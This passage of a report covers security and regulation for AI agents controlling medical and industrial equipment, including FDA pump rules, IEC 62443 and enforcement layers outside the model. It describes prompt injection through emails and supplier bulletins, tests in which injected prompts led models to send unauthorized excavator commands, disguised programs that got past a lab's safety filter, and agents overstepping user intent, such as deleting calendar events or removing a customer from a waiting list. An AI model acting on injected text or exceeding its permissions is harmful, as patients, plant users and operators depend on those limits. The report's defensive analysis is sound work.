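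The algorithm also has to change at both ends of a connection. If a clinic updates a patient's ICD and she collapses in a town where the hospital has an old programmer, the doctor there may be unable to communicate with her device. Letting the ICD fall back to the old algorithm would solve that, but an attacker could request the old algorithm too. The FDA advises against such downgrades unless they are "absolutely necessary for safety reasons", and wants the device to log each one. For emergency access, a manufacturer could allow the old algorithm only at touching distance.

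One reason an AI agent makes replacing cryptography more urgent is that it usually runs on a distant server. Its commands cross more networks than a bedside programmer's do, and the cryptography protecting each link may need replacing.

### Pumps designed to obey another company's software

The closest precedent for an agent that controls a physical device is a set of device classes the FDA created for diabetes equipment. In 2019 it authorized the first "alternate controller enabled" insulin pump, which can take commands from another company's software. Later that year it created a class for the software, called interoperable automated glycemic controller. A similar class for glucose sensors already existed. A patient can combine products from all three classes, and the FDA reviews each product separately instead of approving every combination.

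The regulation for the pumps puts many of the lessons from older devices into law:

- The pump must securely authenticate the controller it is paired with.
- It must tell the controller about its own state, such as the battery level and how much insulin is left.
- It must keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds.
- It must keep a record of commands, confirmations, doses, alarms and lost connections.
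- Its manufacturer must have a procedure for sharing the interface specification and for checking that a partner has implemented it correctly.

Treatment must also stay safe when the connection to the controller fails. Among other duties, the controller's manufacturer must provide clinical data showing that the software works in the patients it is meant for. Tidepool Loop, a regulated product based on the iPhone system that patients built, was reviewed under this class.

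Pumps in the new class give patients much of the freedom to choose a controller that the old MiniMed pumps did, but they also require authentication and keep a record. The FDA has therefore already shown that it can let outside software control an actuator without trusting all outside software.

An AI agent could not simply replace the controller. Existing controllers use defined algorithms, and a manufacturer can repeatedly test how one responds to the same glucose readings. An agent may respond differently each time. It also reads text, and no specification can list every acceptable text input. Its manufacturer would need much more clinical evidence to show that it doses safely.

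A more promising arrangement would have an FDA-cleared controller set the insulin dose and let the agent choose only among the settings that patients can already change. Before the patient goes for a run, for example, the agent could turn on the controller's exercise mode, which aims for a somewhat higher glucose level. The agent would then choose the target while the controller managed the insulin, as the PLC managed the pump in the water tank. A bad choice could still harm the patient, particularly if the agent left the mode on overnight, but the controller's other limits would apply.

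### UpDoc, a conversational insulin adviser

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that talks with adults who have type 2 diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (K253281) describes a patient app, a web portal for clinicians and a cloud service. The cloud service has a conversational part called the UpDoc Agent and a separate clinical part.

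A typical use has five steps.

1. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports her glucose, meals, doses and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad. A glucose meter can also send readings directly.
3. The clinical part applies the clinician's rules and calculates the next dose.
4. The app gives her the instruction.
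5. She injects the insulin herself.

UpDoc therefore only gives advice and doesn't control a pump. The patient can ignore that advice, but someone who trusts the app may take a wrong dose as reliably as a pump would deliver it.

The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, gives further limits. No single adjustment may exceed 20 per cent unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

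The 20 per cent limit applies to each increase, so four increases in a row could still more than double a dose, taking it from 20 units to 24, 28.8, 34.6 and then 41.5. Increases can come as little as three days apart, depending on the insulin and the clinician's plan. The clinician also sets a maximum dose, which the increases cannot exceed.

The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older dose calculator in which patients enter data by keypad. UpDoc submitted software and security tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but it ran no clinical trial. That is reasonable for the dose calculation, which is similar to d-Nav's, but d-Nav has no conversational part.

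Neither document mentions a language model, so a reader can't tell whether the UpDoc Agent uses one, or which. Neither document gives the rate at which the agent records spoken numbers wrongly. If a patient says her glucose is 115 and the agent records 150, the clinical part will correctly apply the rules to the wrong number. With a target range of 80 to 130, it would then have a reason to raise a dose that was already working. Averaging several readings would reduce the effect of one error, but it would not help if the agent kept mishearing the same patient.

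The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes that UpDoc can make without applying again. The company may add languages, accept data from new sources and raise the highest dose that clinicians can set, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic and the tests pass. Replacing a language model is not on the published list, so UpDoc would have to decide under its own procedures whether that change needed a new application.

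Officials and industry disagree about what UpDoc is. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the August discussion paper that the FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI, which produces text or images. Yet *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, cites UpDoc as proof that the FDA can clear a narrow, supervised language-model function. Both could be right if the FDA counts only the software that calculates the dose as the device. In that case, the clearance is good evidence that the FDA accepts a language model that handles the conversation while fixed rules set the dose, but it provides almost no evidence of how the agency would judge a model that chose the dose.

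### The August 2026 discussion paper

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the FDA published on August 18, 2026, sets out the agency's early thinking and includes 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

The paper rates each function on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. According to Innolitics, autonomously prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection would rank below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Advice on adjusting background insulin ranks high even though it is only advice, and adding "talk to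 your doctor" doesn't make it less directive.

The independence axis resembles the five degrees of access, except that it does not separate an agent with fixed limits from one without them, because both act alone. The limits could still lower the rating on the harm axis, since a pump that blocks large doses makes the worst outcome less severe. Manufacturers would then have a strong incentive to build such limits, if the FDA gave credit only for limits outside the model.

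The FDA is considering a pre-sale evaluation similar to the way doctors are examined, with benchmark tests followed by some form of clinical check. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a real clinic but nobody acts on its output. The tests would apply to the finished device, not just the underlying model.

Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements, and several match failures that have already occurred or are easy to foresee. One tests whether the device stays within its purpose under prompt injection. Another covers unit conversions, such as pounds to kilograms, and weight-based doses. The element for agents covers safe planning, human checkpoints before irreversible actions and recognizing when a tool has failed, and the model in the experimental greenhouse would have failed the last of these.

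Benchmarks can find such weaknesses but can't show that they are rare enough for an agent to control an actuator. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, strongly favours this trade because early studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring catches problems that no trial would find, but only after patients have been exposed to them. That is more tolerable for software that drafts a report than for software that injects insulin. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

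The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain which functions count as medical devices, and says only that some agents may be devices and others not. Covington expects formal guidance to take months or years. The FDA's first discussion paper on AI in devices came out in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later.

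The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as varied. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety of these products.

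In September 2026 the FDA also issued draft guidance on surgical robots, and it too is not binding while it remains a draft. A robot that cut tissue without a surgeon directing it would be near the top of both axes. The February security guidance uses a connected surgical robot as an example of a device that may need more frequent updates than a thermometer, because its flaws could do much more harm.

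### An agent sold as part of a device

If a manufacturer sold an insulin pump with an agent that adjusts the dose, the FDA would review the pump and the agent together, and section 524B would apply to both. The manufacturer would need a plan for flaws in the agent as well as in the pump, and its threat model should cover the text the agent reads.

The weak point is the AI model, which the manufacturer will often rent from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The FDA holds the manufacturer responsible for the finished device, but the developer may change the model on its own schedule. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency has asked how manufacturers should detect such changes and has proposed a voluntary file in which developers could describe their models to the FDA in confidence. Until the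 rules are clearer, a careful manufacturer would insist on a fixed version of the model and on notice before the developer withdraws it.

Software sold with a medical device doesn't always need FDA review. Since 2024, Dexcom's non-prescription glucose sensors have come with generative AI that offers personal wellness advice. Dexcom said it didn't have to apply to the FDA for this feature, MedTech Dive reports. An agent that changed insulin doses would be very unlikely to count as offering wellness advice.

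### An agent that a hospital connects itself

If a hospital builds an agent from a general AI model and gives it access to the hospital's existing infusion pumps, the agent may well meet the legal definition of a device, because the hospital intends it to treat patients. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the definition excludes some software that advises professionals, but only if the professional can independently review the reasons for its advice. An agent that prepares a change for a nurse to check might qualify for this exception, but one that sends the command itself gives the nurse nothing to review beforehand.

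Even if the agent is legally a device, section 524B takes effect only when someone applies to the FDA. A hospital that builds software for its own wards does not sell it, so it may never apply. The pump's manufacturer also did not validate, install or authorize the agent, so the manufacturer's bill of materials would not list it and the manufacturer's patches would not cover it.

The FDA's guidance for pump manufacturers would still offer some protection. Manufacturers should plan for a hostile hospital network, and a pump that follows the guidance would reject unauthorized connections and check values against safe limits. This would protect patients from some of the agent's errors even if nobody had reviewed the agent. An older pump may have none of these protections, so the hospital would have to build them itself or keep the agent away from the pump.

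### A general assistant that a patient connects at home

A patient might also ask a general AI assistant to manage her pump. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's authority. The assistant's developer would say that it never intended the product to treat diabetes, and the patient is not a manufacturer either. No regulator would have examined the assistant and pump together, just as none had examined the early OpenAPS users' systems.

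Most of the protection would again have to come from the pump. The FDA says security controls should not aim to keep users from their own data, so the assistant could reasonably read her glucose history and help her spot patterns. But a pump that accepts only authenticated controllers would reject commands sent directly by the assistant.

But many assistants can now operate a phone or computer through its screen. If the patient let one use the pump's official app, the pump would receive an authenticated command from an approved controller, and nothing in the message would show that the assistant had chosen the dose. A maximum dose set in the pump would still apply. For larger doses, the pump could also require the patient to press a physical button, giving her a chance to notice a dose she hadn't requested.

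## What does IEC 62443 require, and where would an AI agent fit?

Makers and owners of industrial equipment that the FDA doesn't regulate, such as the controllers in a water plant, can use IEC 62443, a series of international security standards for industrial control systems. Engineers have also applied it to medical devices, buildings and transport. Its main technical parts date from 2013 to 2020, before AI agents could operate equipment, so they have no separate rules for agents. However, their rules for software that sends commands also apply to agents.

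### Who writes the standards and whom they bind

The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a global standards body, both publish the IEC 62443 series. An ISA committee drafts nearly all of it. The two versions have the same technical content, according to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards.

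Different parts of IEC 62443 apply to different companies. Part 2-1 covers a plant owner's security programme, and Part 3-2 covers how to assess risks and divide up the plant. Part 2-4 is for the integrators who design and install a control system and the contractors who maintain it. Product makers follow Part 4-1 during development, and Part 4-2 lists what each component must be able to do. Part 3-3 has similar requirements for a whole control system.

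With an AI agent, one organization can hold several of these roles. A utility that builds its own agent on a rented AI model is the owner, integrator and product maker, and the model's developer may not follow Part 4-1. The utility is still accountable for running the plant securely, so it has to find out which security practices the developer follows and make up for any that are missing.

The standards are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or a law makes them binding. A utility might, for example, buy only controllers certified under Part 4-2. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, would align Part 4-2 with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. If the EU cites the finished text under that law, manufacturers could use it to show that they comply. The February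 draft may still change, but it keeps the 2019 edition's numbering for the requirements that matter most to agents.

### Zones, conduits and seven requirements

Under Part 3-2, the owner divides the plant into zones and connects them only through conduits, so that an intruder in one zone can't easily reach the next. The owner may group equipment by function, location, importance or the organization responsible for it, but should keep some equipment separate from the rest, including business computers, safety equipment, wireless devices, and devices that connect through an outside network. An agent whose AI model runs on a vendor's server connects through an outside network, so it shouldn't share a zone with the controllers.

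The owner makes a rough estimate of the risk, draws the zones, and studies in detail any zone where the risk is higher than the owner can tolerate. Part 3-2 lets the owner choose how to estimate risk.

Seven foundational requirements then organize the technical rules for systems and components:

1. Identification and authentication control: establish which person, program or device is connecting.
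2. Use control: allow each of them only the actions it has permission for.
3. System integrity: protect software, settings and messages against tampering.
4. Data confidentiality: keep information from people who shouldn't have it.
5. Restricted data flow: divide the network and block unnecessary traffic.
6. Timely response to events: record and report security violations, and act on them.
7. Resource availability: keep essential functions running when someone tries to overload or disable the system.

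Use control matters most for an agent's own mistakes.

### Security levels describe the attacker

How strictly each requirement applies depends on a security level from 1 to 4. Each level describes the kind of attacker the plant should be able to resist.

| Level | Kind of violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
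| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High |

Real attackers don't always fit one row of the table. Vitek Boden, who spilled the sewage in Maroochy, had expert knowledge of the system and a strong motive but modest equipment. AI also makes the skills column less reliable, as the NSA's August warning about AI-written scripts showed. An owner who chose level 2 a few years ago, assuming that only specialists could attack a controller, should reconsider that choice.

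IEC 62443 uses the same four numbers for three kinds of security level. The target level is what the owner decides a zone needs after assessing the risk. The capability level is what a product can provide by itself when properly installed and configured. The achieved level is what the running plant actually has. A controller with a capability level of 3 could achieve much less if nobody changed its default password, a mistake that helped the attackers in Poland.

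Levels can also differ between the seven requirements. A water plant's operator might set a target of 3 for use control and 1 for confidentiality if it isn't concerned about outsiders learning how full the tanks are. These security levels are separate from safety integrity levels, which rate how reliably a safety function works.

### The requirements that bear most on an agent

The CENELEC draft gives the level at which each component requirement (CR) first applies.

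| Requirement | Number | Applies from level |
|---|---|---|
| Check incoming data | CR 3.5 | 1 |
| Set outputs to a predetermined state | CR 3.6 | 1 |
| Identify programs and devices | CR 1.2 | 2 |
| Limit what programs and devices may do | CR 2.1, enhancement 1 | 2 |
| Identify each program and device uniquely | CR 1.2, enhancement 1 | 3 |
| Require dual approval for serious actions | CR 2.1, enhancement 4 | 4 |

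A component that meets CR 1.2 identifies and authenticates the programs and devices that connect to it, and proves its own identity to them. At level 2, several programs may share an identity, so the log might not show whether the agent or another program changed a setpoint. Only level 3 requires unique identities, but an agent should have one even in a level 2 plant.

CR 2.1 covers only human users at level 1. Its first enhancement extends use control to programs and devices and adds the principle of least privilege. In the draft, the requirement covers all users, but the pass criterion at level 2 mentions only human ones. An evaluator who applied that criterion literally could pass a controller without checking what it allows an agent to do. CENELEC should correct this inconsistency before it publishes the final version.

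The draft also notes that a user's permissions may vary with the time, the location and the means of access. It doesn't list the state of the plant, though that often determines whether a command is safe. An agent allowed to drain a tank on weekday mornings would still be allowed to do so if the plant were on fire at that time.

Dual approval is closer to what an agent needs. It applies "when action can result in serious impact on the essential functions", and the draft gives the example of changing the setpoint of a critical process. It isn't meant for emergency shutdowns, where waiting for a second person could lead to deaths. The standard requires it only at level 4, which covers defences against the most capable attackers, and most small plants are unlikely to aim for that level. An owner can still adopt it for an agent's commands at any level.

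The requirement also doesn't specify that both approvers must be people, so two agents could arguably satisfy it, even if they ran on the same model. In the simulated nuclear control room, a safety adviser that shared the operators' model didn't reliably stop the impostors. At least one approver should therefore be a person or a check that doesn't use the model.

Restricted data flow covers network segmentation (CR 5.1), protection at the boundary of each zone (CR 5.2), and limits on general-purpose messages between people, such as email (CR 5.3). An agent can undermine these limits without breaking any of them. If it reads email in the office and sends commands to a controller, an email can affect those commands without ever entering the control zone.

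CR 3.5 comes close to describing prompt injection. It is meant to keep a component from misinterpreting data, and one of the draft's examples is "unintentionally interpreting data as instructions". The usual checks cover the length, format and meaning of the input. They work well for a controller that expects a number but are far weaker for an agent that expects ordinary prose, because a malicious sentence in a supplier's bulletin has a valid format.

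CR 3.5 can also help the controller catch an agent's mistakes. The draft mentions misplaced decimal points and out-of-range values, and Oldsmar lacked a check of that kind. Someone still has to set the allowed range in the controller for each plant.

CR 3.6 requires a component to put its outputs in a predetermined state if an attack stops it from operating normally. The draft gives three options, which are to switch the output off, hold the last good value, or go to a fixed value chosen in advance. The right choice depends on the process. For example, a pump that adds 200 grams of chlorine an hour to water flowing at 100 cubic metres an hour produces a concentration of 2 milligrams per litre. Holding that rate when the flow halves would double the concentration to 4 milligrams per litre, while switching the pump off would send out undisinfected water.

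The condition "as a result of an attack" also excludes most of an agent's failures. A controller that receives a bad setpoint from an authorized agent is operating normally, so nothing in CR 3.6 stops it from applying that setpoint.

### A small water plant with an agent

The effect of an agent's position is easiest to see in an example. A small plant pumps water from a well, adds chlorine and stores the water in a tank. Its owner divides it into four zones:

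- The business zone has the office computers, email and maintenance records.
- The supervisory zone has the operator's screen and a store of past readings.
- The control zone has two PLCs, one for the pumps and one for the chlorine.
- The safety zone has a separate controller that stops the chlorine pump if its own sensor detects too much.

The owner sets a target level of 1 for the business zone, 2 for the supervisory and control zones, and 3 for the safety zone. These levels are illustrative, since the right ones depend on the plant's risk assessment.

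The owner first puts the agent in the business zone. Every 15 minutes, the supervisory zone pushes a copy of the readings through a one-way conduit. The agent combines them with the weather forecast and maintenance records, and recommends a pumping schedule for the next day. The operator reads the recommendation and enters any changes by hand.

The target security levels can stay the same because the agent adds no new path into the plant. A prompt injection could still produce a bad recommendation, and a tired operator might follow it. But an attacker would have to fool both the agent and the operator, and the PLC's limits would still apply.

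After a few months, the owner wants the agent to adjust the chlorine too. Readings that are 15 minutes old are good enough for planning tomorrow's pumping, but not for responding to a sudden change in the water. So the owner moves the agent next to the controllers, while its AI model stays on the vendor's server.

| | Agent in the business zone | Agent beside the controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Copied out every 15 minutes | Read directly |
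| Commands | None | Chlorine setpoint |
| New outside link near the controllers | None | To the AI model's server |
| Target level of the agent's zone | 1 | 3 |
| Target level of the control zone | 2 | 3 |
| Target level of the safety zone | 3 | 3 |

The agent now gets its own zone, with one conduit to the vendor and another to the chlorine PLC. The targets rise because a skilled attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems would have a new route to the chlorine. The safety zone keeps its target and gets no conduit from the agent, because Triton showed what intruders can attempt once they reach a safety controller.

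The higher target may be expensive to meet. If the chlorine PLC has a capability level of only 2, the owner must replace it or add protection around it, such as a gateway that authenticates the agent on the PLC's behalf. Once the system is running, the owner measures the achieved level to see whether the gateway has raised it to the target.

Level 3 improves security by requiring that the agent have a unique identity, that hardware protect the keys that prove it, and that the equipment refuse connections from untrusted networks unless someone in an assigned role has approved them. The CENELEC draft notes that every network counts as untrusted under zero trust, an approach that doesn't trust a connection based on where it comes from. That is a sensible assumption for an agent's links, because the Polish attackers arrived through a private network that was supposed to be safe.

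However, none of these measures checks whether the chlorine dose makes sense. A stranger who gets a malicious sentence into a supplier's bulletin needs only simple means and generic skills, so he would count as a level 2 attacker under the standard. He could still get past level 3 protections, because the command would come from the real agent over an approved connection. Level 4 would help mainly by adding dual approval.

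Restricting what the conduit carries helps more than raising the security level. The gateway could pass only new chlorine setpoints between 1.5 and 2.5 milligrams per litre. An injection could then move the dose within that range but couldn't stop the pumps or switch off an alarm. Running the model inside the plant would remove the link to the vendor, but the injected text could still arrive with the supplier's bulletin.

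The series also protects "essential functions", which are the safety functions, the control of the process, and the operator's ability to see and change what the plant is doing. According to ISAGCA, these must keep working even when a firewall cuts a zone off from the others. If the agent is in the business zone, the owner can cut it off at any time and lose only its recommendations. If the agent sits beside the controllers, it can become part of an essential function without anyone deciding that it should. For example, if the owner removed the PLC's own chlorine logic because the agent did the job better, closing the conduit during an attack would leave nothing controlling the chlorine. The PLC should therefore keep enough logic to run the process alone.

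### The December 2025 guidance

The most direct official advice on AI in such plants is still the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners. It uses the Purdue model, which divides a plant into layers, to describe where AI is usually used. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, controllers at level 1, and the operators' screens for a single process at level 2. Systems that supervise the whole site are at level 3, and the business networks are at levels 4 and 5. These numbers are unrelated to the security levels in IEC 62443.

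In the guidance, systems at levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive machine learning, such as a model that detects unusual vibration in a motor. Some modern controllers already run small models of this kind. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and the guidance's table of examples lists AI agents only at those levels. The water plant's first arrangement fits this pattern. The second arrangement puts an agent among the controllers, where the agencies' examples are simpler models that do one narrow job.

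The table describes common uses and doesn't forbid others. But the second arrangement goes against the agencies' advice to push data out of the OT network and to limit active control without a person in the loop. Where AI does change control logic, CISA and its partners recommend requiring a person to step in at set points, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor.

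Other recommendations would fill gaps in a level 2 plant. The log should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. The owner should decide in advance how poor the AI's output may get before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Contracts should let the owner switch AI features off and require the vendor to report any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

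The agencies' firmest advice is not to let language models make safety decisions, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Newer models invent less, which weakens the second reason somewhat. But the agencies also say that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and a lower error rate alone doesn't satisfy those standards.

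Whether an agent's decision is a safety decision can depend on what other protections exist. Choosing a chlorine dose is ordinary process control if a separate controller reliably stops an overdose, but if nothing else would stop one, every dose the agent chooses is a safety decision. By that reasoning, the water plant's owner could let the agent adjust the chlorine only because the safety zone exists, and would have to stop the agent whenever the safety controller was out of service.

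The guidance is voluntary, like IEC 62443 itself. Companies including BP, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks contributed to it.

### Are the existing requirements enough?

Supporters of IEC 62443 can make a good case that its existing controls suit AI agents. The standards already treat a program as a user that must identify itself and stay within its permissions. An owner who gives an agent few permissions and a narrow conduit limits the harm from a prompt injection, an invented reading or a misplaced decimal point, without having to know which occurred. Engineers have long had to plan for intruders taking control of trusted computers, and an unreliable agent needs much the same containment.

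ISA's *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a 2025 position paper, describes the IEC 62443 series as a flexible and comprehensive framework for current and future vulnerabilities. ISA develops and sells the standards, so it has an interest in promoting them. By contrast, the paper calls AI immature and poorly understood, with "no well-established assurance regime". It lists prompt injection and excessive agency, in which an AI system has more freedom to act than it should, among new forms of attack.

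Belliardi (2026) writes in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* that AI in manufacturing must still meet the current standards. He is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for the series, though he was giving his own opinions. He explains that the standards assume stable roles, risks that someone can estimate, incidents that engineers can reproduce, and faults that a patch can fix. But an autonomous agent may change roles and may respond differently to the same input. If it once sets the chlorine too high and engineers can't reproduce the error, they can't easily find the cause or confirm that they have fixed it. Fixing the fault may require retraining the model, which the plant's owner usually can't do.

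Security levels have a related weakness. ISAGCA defines a security level as a measure of confidence that a zone is free from vulnerabilities and "functions in the intended manner", which could include an agent's behaviour. But the four levels differ only in the attacker they are meant to resist, so an owner cannot use them to require that an agent choose a sensible dose 99.99 per cent of the time when nobody is attacking it. Product certificates have the same limit. An evaluator can test whether an agent proves its identity and protects its keys, but Part 4-2 has no test of the agent's judgment, which a model update could change.

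The existing requirements are probably enough to contain an agent if the owner applies them strictly, but not enough to certify one. They also don't force the owner to be strict, because the owner decides which permissions match the agent's responsibilities. A plant could fully meet level 3 with an agent that had permission to change every setpoint on the site.

Standards bodies have started to work on this. Belliardi lists a new IEC series on industrial agents, IEC 63718, which will begin with five parts covering fundamentals, development, application, design patterns and performance measures. In May 2026 the first part was in progress and the other four were in preparation. IEC also has a group on AI in industrial automation and is writing ISO/IEC 22440, a set of requirements for AI in functional safety, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Belliardi considers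 the security standards more urgent than the safety ones and further behind. Thermos (2026), in *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, also argues that security testing and validation have to change for control systems that use AI, though he works for a security company.

A complete revision could take years. ISA and IEC aim to update each standard every five years, yet in June 2025 the current edition of Part 3-3 was still the one from 2013. Interim guidance can come sooner. IEC (2025) published a specification on applying the series to internet-connected industrial devices while its committee was still revising the main parts to cover them. A similar document for agents could extend the series' existing requirements to include a unique identity at every level, dual approval for serious commands at levels below 4, and a predetermined state that doesn't depend on detecting an attack.

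## What should an AI agent be permitted to do, and what should enforce the limits?

An AI agent should have only the permissions its current task needs, and something other than the AI model should enforce them. Limiting permissions this way is called least privilege, and the FDA and IEC 62443 already apply it to people and programs. Enforcement outside the model matters more for an agent, because its owner can easily write a limit into its instructions and assume it will hold.

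The model may misread an instruction. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find room on her calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting other events. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a similar case in Australia in August 2026, in which an AI assistant reserved gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

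Text from an outsider can also override an agent's instructions. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models that planned movements for a simulated excavator. They gave each model 30 prompts containing an attack, once with only task instructions and once with safety instructions. With no other protection, at least 29 of the 30 attacks led to an unauthorized command for each model under either set of instructions, so the safety instructions made almost no difference.

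Current models would resist many more of these attacks. But even with these weak models, conventional software that compared each command with the operator's orders blocked all the attacks and accepted all 30 legitimate commands. A check on whether the excavator could physically make the movement let 26 or 27 attacks through.

Safety instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad requests the agent makes. But the limits belong in an enforcement layer. Every command to the actuator must pass through that layer, and the agent must have no way to change the limits.

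### Seven checks on each command

Suppose a treatment plant lets an agent add a chemical to a mixing tank. The dosing pump accepts at most 5 litres per command, and the tank tolerates up to 100 litres an hour. An enforcement layer between the agent and the pump could make seven checks.

| Check | Rule at this plant | Example of a refused command |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only the dosing agent and the shift operator may use the pump | A dose from the agent that writes reports |
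| Action | The agent may request doses and nothing else | Switching off an alarm |
| Value range | 0 to 5 litres | 50 litres, after a misplaced decimal point |
| Rate of change | At most 1 litre more than the previous dose | 5 litres straight after 1 litre |
| Running total | At most 100 litres in any 60 minutes | The 21st dose of 5 litres within an hour |
| Equipment state | The mixer must be running | Any dose while the mixer is off |
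| Expiry | Each command is valid for 30 seconds | A dose that arrives two minutes late |

The value range looks sufficient until someone adds up the doses. If the agent sends one permitted 5-litre command a minute, the pump delivers 300 litres in an hour, three times what the tank tolerates. The enforcement layer should therefore accept a new dose of *q* litres only if

*q* + (litres delivered in the previous 60 minutes) ≤ 100.

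At one dose a minute, the agent reaches 100 litres with its 20th command. The enforcement layer blocks the 21st, and the agent has to wait until the first dose is an hour old.

The total must cover any 60-minute period, not each clock hour. If the counter reset at 2:00, the agent could deliver 100 litres between 1:40 and 2:00 and another 100 by 2:20, for a total of 200 litres in 40 minutes. The total must also include doses from every source, because two agents with separate 100-litre allowances could together deliver 200 litres.

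Measuring the liquid is more reliable than counting commands. If the reply to a command gets lost, software may send the command again, and the tank receives two doses. A flow meter would record both. Giving each command a unique number would prevent the second dose, because the pump could detect the duplicate and discard it.

The limit on the rate of change mostly delays large changes. An agent can still go from 1 litre to 5 in four steps, just as UpDoc's successive permitted increases can more than double an insulin dose. The check on equipment state depends on an accurate sensor.

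### Limits in the machine's own software

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, put the limits on their AI agent in the software that already controlled the mirror-making machine. The machine uses magnetron sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a piece of material and the atoms settle on a glass plate. Each mirror needed 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent wrote the recipes that set the timing of the layers, and it ran on Claude Fable 5.1 for every mirror it completed.

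The control software offers agents 17 tools in three tiers. The lowest tier only reads the machine's state, the middle one also runs recipes, and the highest also commands devices directly. The agent had a key for the middle tier. The software applies five checks:

1. A licence setting determines whether agents can connect at all.
2. Each agent's key carries a tier.
3. Site-wide ceilings can lower the tier of any key.
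4. The software compares every command with the tier of its key.
5. Interlocks, which are fixed rules against unsafe actions, apply to whatever remains.

The interlocks also apply to a person at the control panel, so the laboratory didn't need a separate set for the agent.

In one case, these checks blocked three of the agent's uploads because the machine was in local mode. The agent had instructions to stop in that situation, but it kept checking whether the mode had changed.

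In the first two mirrors, each pair of layers was about 20 per cent too thick, because carbon built up faster than the laboratory's records indicated. After the agent received the measurements, it corrected the recipe twice, and the next two mirrors were off by 2.26 and 0.79 per cent. The researchers had set a limit of 3 per cent in advance.

Nobody deliberately tried to break the checks, and Penkov and colleagues don't claim that the checks would resist an attack. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software.

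Another laboratory did test its limits by attacking them. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent write programs for an experiment on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. A safety filter first runs each program in a simulation and compares every operation with the limits the operator has set for each device. If the program passes, the filter issues a permission that works once and only for that program. Sensitive operations need a person's permission. The researchers gave the agent no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms, which is the simplest form of least privilege.

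Their test campaign used 1,932 programs. The filter blocked every open attempt to push a device past a limit, including attempts that used many repeated steps. It also approved all 631 legitimate programs in the control set. If those are typical of the laboratory's work, the true rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5 per cent.

Some disguised programs got through the filter. No screen of program code can detect every way of writing a forbidden operation, the simulation leaves out some features of the real devices, and the researchers had not yet closed one route around the review. The filter therefore protects much better against an agent's mistakes than against a determined attacker.

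It also checks each program separately. That works for a laser's frequency, where a new setting replaces the old one, but it would not be enough for the dosing pump, because earlier doses remain in the tank.

### Permission that is out of date

A command that was right when someone approved it can be wrong by the time the machine acts. For example, an operator might approve dumping soil at a site, then close the site because people have walked into it. Heydari Shahna and colleagues designed their excavator's permissions to address this problem.

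Each permission works once, expires, and covers one exact movement. Just before the movement starts, a gateway rechecks that the operator's current orders allow it and that the excavator's arm is still close to where it was when the movement was approved. The software repeats its checks every 10 milliseconds while the arm moves.

The gateway started no unauthorized movement in 552 simulated attacks and allowed all 120 legitimate requests. However, 48 of those attacks could not have caused an unauthorized movement under any of the designs tested, so 504 is the fairer number of attacks to count.

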